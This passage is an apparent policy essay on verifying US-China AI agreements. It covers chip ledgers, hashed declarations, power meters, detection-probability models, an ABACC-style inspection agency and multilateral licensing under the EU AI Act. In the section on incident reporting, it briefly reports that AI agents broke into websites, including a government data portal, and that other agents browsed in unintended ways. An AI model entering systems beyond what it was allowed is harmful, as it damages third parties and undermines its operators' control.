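Gains in efficiency are a slower problem but probably a bigger one. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is now. If better methods halved the compute needed for a dangerous model every year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years, and the site would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary air-conditioned building. Developers can also spread a run over several smaller sites, or improve an existing model without a new training run by giving it more compute when it answers questions.

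An agreement could lower its limits as methods improved. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would still work with lower limits, since inspectors would be following each chip anyway, but the search for hidden sites would fail. Lower limits would also cover more universities and ordinary companies.

Any AI treaty would be hard to keep current, because new models with new abilities appear within months, much faster than Euratom can change its rules. An agreement could let officials update its compute limits without amending the treaty, as ABACC's commission does with technical procedures, but both governments would have to be willing to delegate such an important decision.

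Civil and military uses are also harder to separate in AI. Euratom can leave out material that France has assigned to defence because the material is in a particular place and someone has to move it to change its use. An operator can switch the same AI chips from serving customers in the morning to serving an intelligence agency in the afternoon just by loading different software. Excluding military data centres would therefore create a large loophole, but including them would mean inspecting military computing.

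Daley thinks better monitoring of chip use can make agreement harder. Records of that use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. Better analysis of these records helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also helps spies learn secrets. A government that fears spying will release less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying and leads the other side to ask for more access.

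He wants the inspected side to be able to check exactly what information leaves through the agreed channels. Hashes are an attempt at this. He admits that nobody knows whether they would work against a government, and no technical device can stop the other side from combining the results with what its spies already know.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some doubt would have remained with either number. Daley argues that both figures were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than scientific findings. The two governments also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

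The chip ledger involves the same kind of choice. Inspectors can calculate the number of checks once somebody has chosen d and β, but they can't calculate whether a 5% chance of missing 1,000 chips is acceptable. A government that wanted an agreement could settle for 300 checks. An opponent of the agreement could insist on detecting ten missing chips, which means checking about a quarter of the chips in the country's declared data centres, and could present this as a purely technical requirement.

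An opponent of AI inspections could exaggerate a real way to cheat. During the test-ban debates, critics correctly pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How much this mattered depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and critics tended to choose the ones that made cheating look easiest. Someone will certainly do the same with hidden data centres, for which even honest estimates already span a wide range.

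Daley suggests testing the methods jointly before either government commits to a number. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and the later test-ban treaty adopted many of its ideas. That work took two decades, but an AI version would have to produce its first results much sooner. The AI version could start with Kimpson and colleagues' power meter, which still needs a trial at a real data centre.

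## A mutual inspection agency for the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. As of late November 2026, there was no public sign that they had agreed to inspections or any other way of checking what each other's developers were doing.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that channel did not continue under the next American administration. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

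On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American export controls on chips. Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week.

The White House fact sheet has only three sentences on the subject, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes in full. The two governments agreed to start a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold another exchange by November and set up a communication channel for incidents. China's list of outcomes, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), has the same items, though it calls the technology AI where the American text uses Trump's preferred name, "super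 intelligence". Neither text defines an incident, requires anyone to report one or provides for verification.

Bessent was a little more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging advice is useful, but it doesn't let either government see the other's test results.

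Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that they would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would take place, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

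Bessent also told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard in any case, because inspectors could watch an officer approve a machine's recommendation during an exercise but couldn't know whether the armed forces would keep that step in a war.

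Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He seems less opposed to rules that he and Xi make between themselves, so he might prefer a two-country agency to a global one.

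### An agency modelled on ABACC

The agency below is a thought experiment, adapted from ABACC for illustration, and not a plan that either government has put forward.

The two governments would first need to make a promise that inspectors could check. The least demanding useful promise is probably to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts and every training run above an agreed size, and to allow no undeclared large runs. As under Euratom's rules, inspectors would check whether companies do what they declared, and the promise would not limit what companies may train.

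| Part | ABACC | US-China agency |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Two members from each country | Two members from each country |
| Secretariat | Equal numbers of officers, in Rio de Janeiro | Equal numbers of officers, perhaps in Geneva or Singapore |
| Ledger | Nuclear material at each plant | Chips at each large data centre, and large training runs |
| Inspectors | Engineers and regulators from the other country | Specialists from the other country's public laboratories and universities |
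| Sites | Declared nuclear facilities | Declared data centres, and a few short-notice visits elsewhere each year |
| Breach | The commission informs the governments | Both governments get the evidence at once, and the operator pauses the disputed run |

The inspectors would come from public laboratories because an engineer from Google would almost certainly learn something useful to Google while inspecting Alibaba. They would know less than industry engineers about how a company might disguise a training run, so the agency would give up one of ABACC's strengths.

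A full ledger would also give an enemy a list of targets, so both governments would be reluctant to hand one over. Each country could instead keep its own list and give the secretariat a hash of every entry. If anyone later changed an entry, it would no longer match its hash. Each entry would need to include a secret random number, or the other side could guess serial numbers and test them against the hashes. The secretariat would pick 300 hashes at random, the country would reveal those entries, and inspectors would go to find the chips.

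This would hide most, but not all, of the list. The number of hashes would reveal the number of chips, and a random sample of 300 would probably include a chip from any site that held more than 1% of the total. The largest sites are already visible from space, so that loss of secrecy may be tolerable.

Suppose a power meter at a Chinese data centre records a pattern typical of a training run, though the operator has declared only work for customers. The secretariat would ask for an explanation within a day, and American inspectors would arrive within three days. The commission might then split two to two. The agreement could require the secretariat to send the evidence to both governments before the commission meets, so that neither side could suppress it.

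The power to pause the run matters because copying a finished model takes only minutes, but it would also let each government delay the other's developers. Pausing 100,000 chips for 48 hours would lose 4.8 million chip-hours, worth nearly $10 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The agreement could limit each side to a few pauses a year to discourage harassment. The host government would have to enforce each pause, because the two countries have no common court.

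### Would the nuclear conditions hold?

**Shared interests** between the United States and China lie mostly in avoiding accidents. One worry is that one country's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, could break into the other's infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing shares this concern and also fears that AI could help small groups misuse biology.

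That is a good reason to have an incident channel but a weaker reason to accept limits on AI development. Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear weapons, but neither the United States nor China has offered to give up any kind of AI. In September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

The United States and China are more **symmetrical** than the two Koreas were. Both have large data centres and several competing developers, so one set of rules could cover them. But the United States has better chips. Bessent, while defending American export controls, said that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind". Rules that applied only to the most advanced chips would therefore open more of America's industry to inspection than of China's.

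Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. The ledger would have to include computing rented abroad, or a developer could keep a large run off the ledger by using another country's data centre.

Technical contacts are the weakest point. Argentine and Brazilian engineers had known each other for well over a decade when they drafted the SCCC. The United States and China held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after Geneva. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, finds this remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

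Trade negotiators now coordinate most of the talks. This is an advantage, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, because the negotiators meet often and their channel is fairly stable. That may keep the talks going, but trade officials are unlikely to know how a training run could be disguised. They may also be tempted to exchange inspections for lower tariffs.

**Authority over companies** is probably sufficient in both countries. Trump exaggerated when he told CBS News that in China "whatever President Xi says goes", but a Chinese developer would be very unlikely to turn away inspectors whom Xi had agreed to admit. American companies could go to court. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since both countries admit international inspectors to private chemical plants under it. A 1998 American law lets the government seek a warrant if a plant's owner refuses.

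Getting an agreement through Congress may be the harder part. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he has promised China. But it could give him more room on AI, because some Democrats want much tighter rules than he does. One of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development.

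**Tolerance of rival inspectors** has hardly been tested. Chemical inspectors work for an international organisation rather than a rival government. The closest case may be from 2022, when China let American officials inspect the work of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audit companies listed in the United States. China had refused for years, and gave way after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Although the inspections were one-way and concerned audits rather than advanced technology, they suggest China will accept American inspectors if the consequences of refusing are serious enough.

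### How likely must detection be?

Suppose that a government gains g if it cheats without being caught, and loses L if the other side catches it. Complying brings it neither a gain nor a loss. If p is the chance of detection, the average result of cheating is:

(1 − p)g − pL

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which requires:

p ≥ g/(g + L)

If g is twice L, inspectors need at least a two-thirds chance of catching the cheat.

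The formula assumes that a government that is caught loses everything it gained. This is plausible for uranium that inspectors find in a store, but less so for a model that someone has already copied. If the cheat can keep half the gain, the necessary chance rises to g/(½g + L):

| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the cheat keeps nothing | Detection needed if the cheat keeps half |
|---|---|---|
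| Half of L | 33% | 40% |
| Equal to L | 50% | 67% |
| Twice L | 67% | 100% |
| Five times L | 83% | Impossible |

If a country gains five times as much from cheating as it loses when caught, and keeps half the gain even then, certain detection will not deter it. Stopping a banned run before it finishes may therefore matter more than slightly improving the odds of detecting it afterwards.

Occasional visits would fall far short of these figures. Suppose China declares 150 data centres and American inspectors may visit 20 a year, chosen at random. If one site hosts a banned run for two months, the inspectors will make about three visits in that time and have about a 2% chance of visiting that site. If only 30 of the sites are large enough for the run, and the inspectors visit only those, the chance rises to about 11%.

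The agency would therefore need instruments that stay on site, preferably of several kinds. Three methods that each had a one-in-three chance of detecting the run would together have about a 70% chance if they were independent, but a trick that fooled one might also fool the others.

The model leaves out a good deal, including false alarms. If an honest government had a 10% chance of being wrongly accused and suffering the loss L, compliance would be less attractive, and the two-thirds in the example would rise to 70%.

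It also treats cheating as a single decision. If each banned run had a 20% chance of detection, a country that needed five would have about a 67% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 20% for a country that needed only one.

The biggest omission is probably that nobody knows g or L. A government that believed a single training run could decide the AI race would put g so high that no realistic inspection could deter it. L is uncertain too, since the only punishment comes from the other government, which may not want to end an agreement it finds useful. A government might also cheat without hope of gain, because it feared the other side was already cheating. Inspections can ease that fear even when they are too weak to deter a government determined to cheat.

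### Inspectors who are also spies

An American company would have good reason to worry about Chinese inspectors in its data centre. They could see how it connects and cools its chips, and work out from the power use how often it trains new models. They might also leave a listening device behind or notice what would be easy to sabotage.

The politics of mutual inspection are worse than usual at the moment. Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, and senators would certainly raise this in a debate about letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. China's foreign ministry has called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia has said its board has no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised. The two presidents did not discuss the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military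 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The best reply is that inspectors don't need to go everywhere. American inspectors spent years at the gate of a Soviet missile factory without entering it, and a power meter could likewise sit outside a data centre. The host would still worry about what was inside the meter. The inspectors could bring ten identical meters and let the host choose one to install and take the other nine apart. If all ten contained a hidden transmitter, the host would find it. If only one did, there would be a 90% chance that the host dismantled that one.

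This reply is convincing for counting chips and measuring power, but much less so if inspectors have to check what an authorised training run is computing, because the evidence they need is close to what the company most wants to hide.

China would also want to protect information about how it obtained its chips. American officials have been investigating the alleged smuggling of advanced chips into China, and a ledger with serial numbers could show which chips had arrived illegally and perhaps who had sold them. Inspectors could ignore the manufacturer's serial numbers and attach their own numbered tags, which would still stop an operator from showing the same chip twice. But they would still recognise banned models. The United States might have to promise not to use inspections to enforce its export controls, and Congress would probably strongly oppose that.

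### Would China use the agency to slow the leader?

Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow American AI development, arguing that a slowdown could help China get ahead. He told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want to put the United States in "a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

The concern is reasonable. Suppose that American developers could use 10^27 operations for a training run next year and Chinese developers 10^26. Limiting both to 10^26 would shrink the largest possible American run by a factor of ten without constraining Chinese developers. China would have an incentive to support such a limit even if it cared little about safety.

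But an agency that only checked declarations would not slow either country down, so the objection applies only to a later agreement on limits. Having the lead may even make it easier for the United States to begin. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the AI talks.

China suspects the opposite, that the United States wants to preserve its lead. Xi told Trump in September that the two sides should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Two months later, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its chip rules, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for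 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), thinks the United States must now take concrete steps to undo the damage.

China may not want a general slowdown. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks China has a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, but expects it to speed up its work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead. If that is right, China would probably welcome an incident channel but resist a limit on training as firmly as Trump does.

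The United States could perhaps license better chips for China on condition that they went to declared sites, where inspectors could count them. China would get computing power, and the United States would see how China used it. The offer would need to be generous. The most advanced chip that China can now buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent admits it has had few orders. Trump has suggested that sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, might be possible in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced.

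### Incidents that nobody has to report

An incident channel can carry only what the two governments know and are willing to share. The September texts don't require companies to report incidents to their own government, or either government to pass those reports to the other.

American laboratories have disclosed most of the known incidents. OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". If they continued to disclose less, the United States would look more dangerous because it was more open, and American companies might question whether to keep reporting incidents.

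Each government could fix part of this by requiring its own developers to report a short list of events, such as an agent entering somebody else's computer without permission. Euratom has a similar rule for nuclear companies, and neither government would need to admit foreign inspectors to adopt one for AI.

Incidents that cross a border are also hard to hide, because the victim has records too. In October 2026 a team of security researchers with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that some agents had browsed the web in ways the company had not intended during tests of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. Outsiders noticed the agents without help from an incident channel.

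Each government could therefore compare the notices it received with the intrusions it had found. If the United States traced ten accidental intrusions to Chinese laboratories but had received notices of only two, it would know how reliable the channel was. The comparison would not cover accidents that stayed inside a laboratory, because the other government would have no intrusion to find.

### Starting with notices and tests

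Xiao argues for practical cooperation on AI safety alongside competition. Both governments could take smaller steps without settling who leads in AI, and engineers from the two countries would get to know each other in the process.

Incident notices are the obvious place to begin, since Trump and Xi have already agreed to them. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, thinks the main questions are who would send and receive the notices in each country and what counts as an incident. He asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would qualify. A narrow definition would be easier to agree on, and it could start with AI agents that enter computer systems in the other country.

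A useful notice would give the time, the network addresses the agents had used, whether they were still running and whom to call. The other side could then look for those addresses in its own records. A notice sent before the victim complained would be more believable than one sent afterwards, though a government could still try to pass off an attack as an accident.

In an emergency, each government also has to answer the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Regular test messages and joint exercises with invented incidents would help build that habit.

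Next, American and Chinese evaluators could run the same safety tests on a model that anyone can download, then compare their scores. Neither side would reveal a secret model, and any disagreement would show which tests were unreliable.

A more ambitious test would be a contest at a rented data centre in a third country. The Chinese team would hide training runs among ordinary work while the American team tried to find them with a power meter, and then the teams would swap roles. If the searchers found 40 runs out of 50, the true detection rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. That would be just about enough in the example where the gain from cheating is twice the loss from being caught, provided that a cheat who was caught kept none of that gain. If they found only 20, both governments would know that they needed better instruments before signing anything that relied on them. The range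 would apply only to the methods the hiding team was willing to use, and both teams would have a reason to save their best methods for later.

After that, the two countries could exchange lists of their largest data centres and allow one trial visit each. They might not go any further. India and Pakistan have never got past exchanging lists, and either the United States or China might decide that an incident channel was reassurance enough. The notices and tests would still be useful, because they could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if no inspector ever entered a data centre.

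## From two-country inspection to licensing many developers

Suppose that the notices and joint tests went well, and that American and Chinese inspectors began visiting each other's data centres. A developer in Toronto or Tokyo would still be outside the arrangement, and nobody would need permission to train anything. The hope that it would grow into common licensing rules for developers everywhere is a stepping-stone argument with four premises:

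1. Two powers can start inspecting sooner than a large group of countries can.
2. Their inspections will produce methods and trust that others can use.
3. Other countries will accept the result, or join it.
4. The inspectors' findings can support licences.

The argument depends on all four being true. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 24%.

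### Are two governments faster than ten?

The United States and China could cover most of the world's AI with one agreement, because they have most of the chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

Mutual inspection is also simplest with two countries. If each pair of countries needs its own arrangement, two countries need one, ten need 45, and 190 need almost 18,000. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral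 ones did. This shows that two countries can usually manage without building an organisation first, though not that they start sooner.

Recent AI politics is less encouraging. In mid-November 2026 the incident mechanism that American and Chinese officials had discussed in September was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. By then the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. The EU's 27 members already have a binding law on AI models.

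Larger groups have therefore made more progress on paper than the two rivals have. But neither the declaration nor the EU law requires a government to open its data centres to a rival's inspectors, and such inspections are probably still easiest to arrange between two countries.

### Methods travel better than trust

A power meter that detects hidden training in a Chinese data centre should also work in an Indian one. Nuclear inspectors have reused methods before, as when the START inspections built on those of the INF Treaty.

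Some methods would be harder to pass on to other countries, because the United States and China would fill the gaps in their inspections with satellites and spies. Arms control treaties call these "national technical means", and some forbid each side to interfere with the other's. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Chile has no comparable intelligence service, so an inspection system that satisfied the United States might leave Chile unsure whether others were complying.

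They also found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other. A larger body would therefore learn less from a US-China agency that relied mainly on visits than from one that relied on meters and seals. The US-China agency would also have to publish its methods, because other countries can't copy a confidential compromise such as the one over Brazil's centrifuges at Resende.

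The trust that two countries build by inspecting each other hardly extends to other countries. Argentina trusts Brazil's declarations partly because Argentine engineers have been inside Brazil's plants. If the United States and China inspected each other, Japan might take some comfort from the American findings, since it is a US ally. Pakistan would have less reason to, and might even suspect that the two powers had agreed to overlook each other's breaches.

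### Would anybody else join?

The nuclear record is mixed. No country accepted the American and Russian invitation to join the INF Treaty's ban, and ABACC still has only two members after 35 years. But the NPT has 191 parties, even though the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, hope for a treaty closer to the NPT. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop developers from building such AI. They expect the two powers to attract nearly all other countries by offering security and access to computing, and by imposing sanctions on those that hold out. Countries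 outside the treaty would not be able to buy AI chips.

That pressure might well work, because so few companies can make the chips. But an AI treaty could require countries to give up something their economies will need, whereas most NPT members gave up a weapon they were not trying to build. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without their own leading models already face a choice between dependency and weakness. The supplier of an American or Chinese system can cut them off or copy their data, but without such systems they may fall behind in business, science and war.

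Argentina and Brazil are also an awkward precedent here, since they thought the NPT unfair and stayed out of it for more than 20 years. The United States and China could probably get most countries to comply with an AI treaty, but convincing them it was fair would be harder. The inspectors would need some goodwill because they would depend on customs officers and whistleblowers in many countries.

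### What an inspector can tell a licensing authority

Nuclear safeguards already affect who may import nuclear material, because the NPT requires its members to export it to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar rule for AI. A country could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if an international agency had found that the country followed agreed safeguards.

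Inspectors could support licences for training in much the same way. They could check whether a run used more compute than its licence allowed, and whether it took place at the declared site. A proven breach would be a good reason to withdraw the licence.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposed treaties and found that in many of them, test results would decide whether a developer could continue. But changing the wording of a test can change the score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warned that such tests could not yet certify a system as safe.

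The tests are also better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer difficult questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them won't necessarily help either. A licensing authority would have to decide whether it would rather risk approving a dangerous model or rejecting a safe one. It could allow a model unless somebody showed that it was dangerous, or refuse it unless the developer showed that it was safe. More inspections would not settle that choice, and the United States and China might choose differently.

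### From a finding to a permission

A multilateral licence would need at least four things that an inspection agency doesn't have: a common threshold, an authority that can grant and withdraw permission, a way to appeal, and a rule for new entrants.

The threshold determines which developers must apply for a license. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals and laws with enormously different thresholds. The last column of this table uses the earlier rough figure for an H100's training performance.

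| Threshold, in operations | Where it appears | Time to reach it with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | The lowest treaty proposal | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 | Another treaty proposal | 3 days |
| 10^25 | EU law | About 10 months |
| 10^26 | A 2023 American executive order, since revoked | About 8 years |

At the bottom of this range, a university department would need a licence. At the top, almost nobody would except the largest companies.

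Any threshold would also have to fall as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year, or by a factor of 27 over three years. Their draft would avoid delays like Euratom's by letting the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

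Withdrawing a licence works best during a training run, before anybody can copy the finished model. Belfield describes two features that future chips could have. One would keep a large run from starting until several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys, and the other would slow or stop a chip that no longer received a valid certificate. These features would make a licence much easier to enforce, but they would also let whoever held the keys switch off another country's data centre, which few governments would welcome.

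An AI regime would probably need to rule on appeals within weeks, because a developer that waited more than two years, as the fuel company at Lingen did, might win a licence for an obsolete model. The people ruling on appeals would probably also need to have access to secret evidence and not work for a competitor's government.

A new entrant needs to know that it can meet the same conditions as established companies. A rule that required a ten-year safety record, for example, might look neutral but would exclude every company founded in the past ten years.

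### An application from Toronto

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations. This would take about two weeks on 1,000 H100s and cost about $700,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The project is small by the standards of the leading developers, but it is above the licensing threshold of 10^22 operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Under their draft, the application would go like this:

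1. Canada must have joined the treaty, or the company could not have the chips.
2. The company must use a monitored site, because the treaty bans larger clusters than 16 H100s anywhere else.
3. Canada reports the planned run to the technical body and gives its staff supervised access to all the training code and data.
4. An American and a Chinese inspector go to the site and check that the run uses only approved methods. Both must agree in writing before it starts.
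5. The technical body can monitor the run, ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

If the Chinese inspector refused, Canada could complain to China, which would have five days to explain. Canada could then take the dispute to the treaty's Executive Council. But the council's initial members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so China could block a ruling against itself. The company could not bring the dispute itself.

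American and Chinese companies would face the same procedure, and the draft bans everyone from training above 10^24 operations, apart from special exemptions. A company in Texas would formally depend on a Chinese inspector as much as one in Toronto would. But the United States, unlike Canada, could respond to an unreasonable refusal by holding up a Chinese run.

The draft is designed to stop superintelligence, so judging it as a licensing system for competing developers is a little unfair. Still, it is a detailed example of what happens when the two inspecting powers also become the licensing authority.

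A wider council could use much of the same procedure with a different voting rule. Suppose that each member wrongly objects to 10% of sound applications and correctly objects to 50% of dangerous ones. If the members judge independently, the results are:

| Voting rule | Sound applications refused | Dangerous applications approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, each with a veto | 19% | 25% |
| Ten members, each with a veto | 65% | 0.1% |
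| Ten members, with seven votes needed to approve | 1% | 17% |

Giving a veto to every new member would make the council very safe but almost useless to applicants. With these made-up numbers, requiring seven votes out of ten is both safer and more useful to applicants than having two vetoes. The advantage would shrink if members voted in blocs or used the same faulty test. The United States and China would also have to give up their vetoes, which they would be reluctant to do.

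### Would the leaders shut the door behind them?

Two governments that licensed the world's AI could protect their own companies. They might approve methods that American and Chinese developers already used and be slow to approve new ones. They would also see the plans of their companies' competitors, because the draft treaty requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments.

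The most ambitious new entrant may be a group of countries. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to build leading models together. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The EU also plans five large computing centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. But Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, on a cluster costing $20.6 billion. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, while the United States had more than a million.

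Those figures support one reply to the duopoly objection. The reply is that AI would be concentrated in two countries with or without a treaty. This is true, but under a treaty a company that is behind couldn't legally try to catch up without a licence. A better reply is that limits would bind the leaders too. If American and Chinese companies had to stop at 10^24 operations, others would have a chance to catch up. That reply would fail if the agreement licensed the leaders to train larger models but refused everyone else.

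Scher and colleagues also point out that the council could admit more members, but its two founders would have to agree. The NPT gives reason to be wary of promises of future equality. It commits the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament, and Brazil still complains that they haven't done enough.

An automatic rule would be more convincing. For example, any member with at least 3% of the world's declared compute could get a seat, and the founders' vetoes could expire after five years. The EU would already qualify for a seat under the 2025 estimate. The agreement could also borrow a clause from the ABACC protocol and promise outside developers treatment no less favourable than American and Chinese developers receive.

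### Rules that other countries did not write

Belfield concedes that critics could attack his chip agreement, like the NPT, for arrogantly dividing countries into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. In 2024 he named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent it. The Emirates have since signed the American-led declaration on supply chains, which suggests that some potential critics would rather join such a group than complain about it.

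China has made a similar complaint. Asked about the declaration, its foreign ministry said that AI should benefit all of humanity and opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", VOA reports. A two-country arrangement would be even more exclusive, so China would find it awkward to defend.

The draft treaty lets the council invite other countries to its discussions, but they would have no vote. It would be more useful to let them help write the licensing rules before the two powers had settled everything. This would slow the negotiations, which would weaken the original reason for starting with two countries. The two powers could avoid this by limiting their bilateral agreement to inspection, where speed matters most, and negotiating the licensing rules in a larger group.

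### Could a good bilateral deal delay a wider one?

Once the United States and China could inspect each other, they might lose interest in involving anybody else. Argentina and Brazil, for example, have used ABACC to resist the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

If an AI agreement limited what the two leaders, the United States and China, could train, they would have a strong reason to widen it. They would not want to hold back their own companies while one in Europe or the Gulf overtook them. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would reach the frontier in perhaps two years. The two countries would have much less reason to widen an agreement that only covered declarations and inspections.

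Countries that start with a bilateral system can still join a broader one, as Argentina and Brazil did when they later joined the NPT. But no comparable AI treaty exists, so the two powers would have to help create one after their own most urgent problem had become less urgent.

An expiry date would help keep a bilateral agreement from delaying a wider treaty. If the agreement lapsed after five years unless the parties had opened talks with other countries, anyone who wanted to keep it would have to support those talks. But the deadline could pass during a crisis, leaving the world with neither agreement. The danger of delay still seems a better reason to add an expiry clause than to reject a bilateral agreement, because there is little sign that a wider inspection treaty is close enough to be delayed.

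### Could Brussels play Euratom's part?

The European Commission already has some of the powers that a regional AI inspectorate would need. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to the European market. Their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Commission can demand documents, request access to a model's source code, and test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Unlike Euratom, it can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. These powers also apply to American and Chinese companies that supply models in Europe.

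A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Companies have extra duties for models above this threshold, including testing them and reporting serious incidents.

This resembles Euratom, where the Commission deals directly with companies, without waiting for national governments, and the Court of Justice can review its decisions. In the Toronto example, a company in Paris could submit its application to the Commission. An international agency would then recheck part of the Commission's work, as the IAEA does with Euratom's.

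But the Act leaves large gaps:

- A developer has to notify the Commission but needs no permission before training.
- The rules for these models don't create a ledger of chips or send inspectors into data centres.
- The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and research on models before they reach the market.
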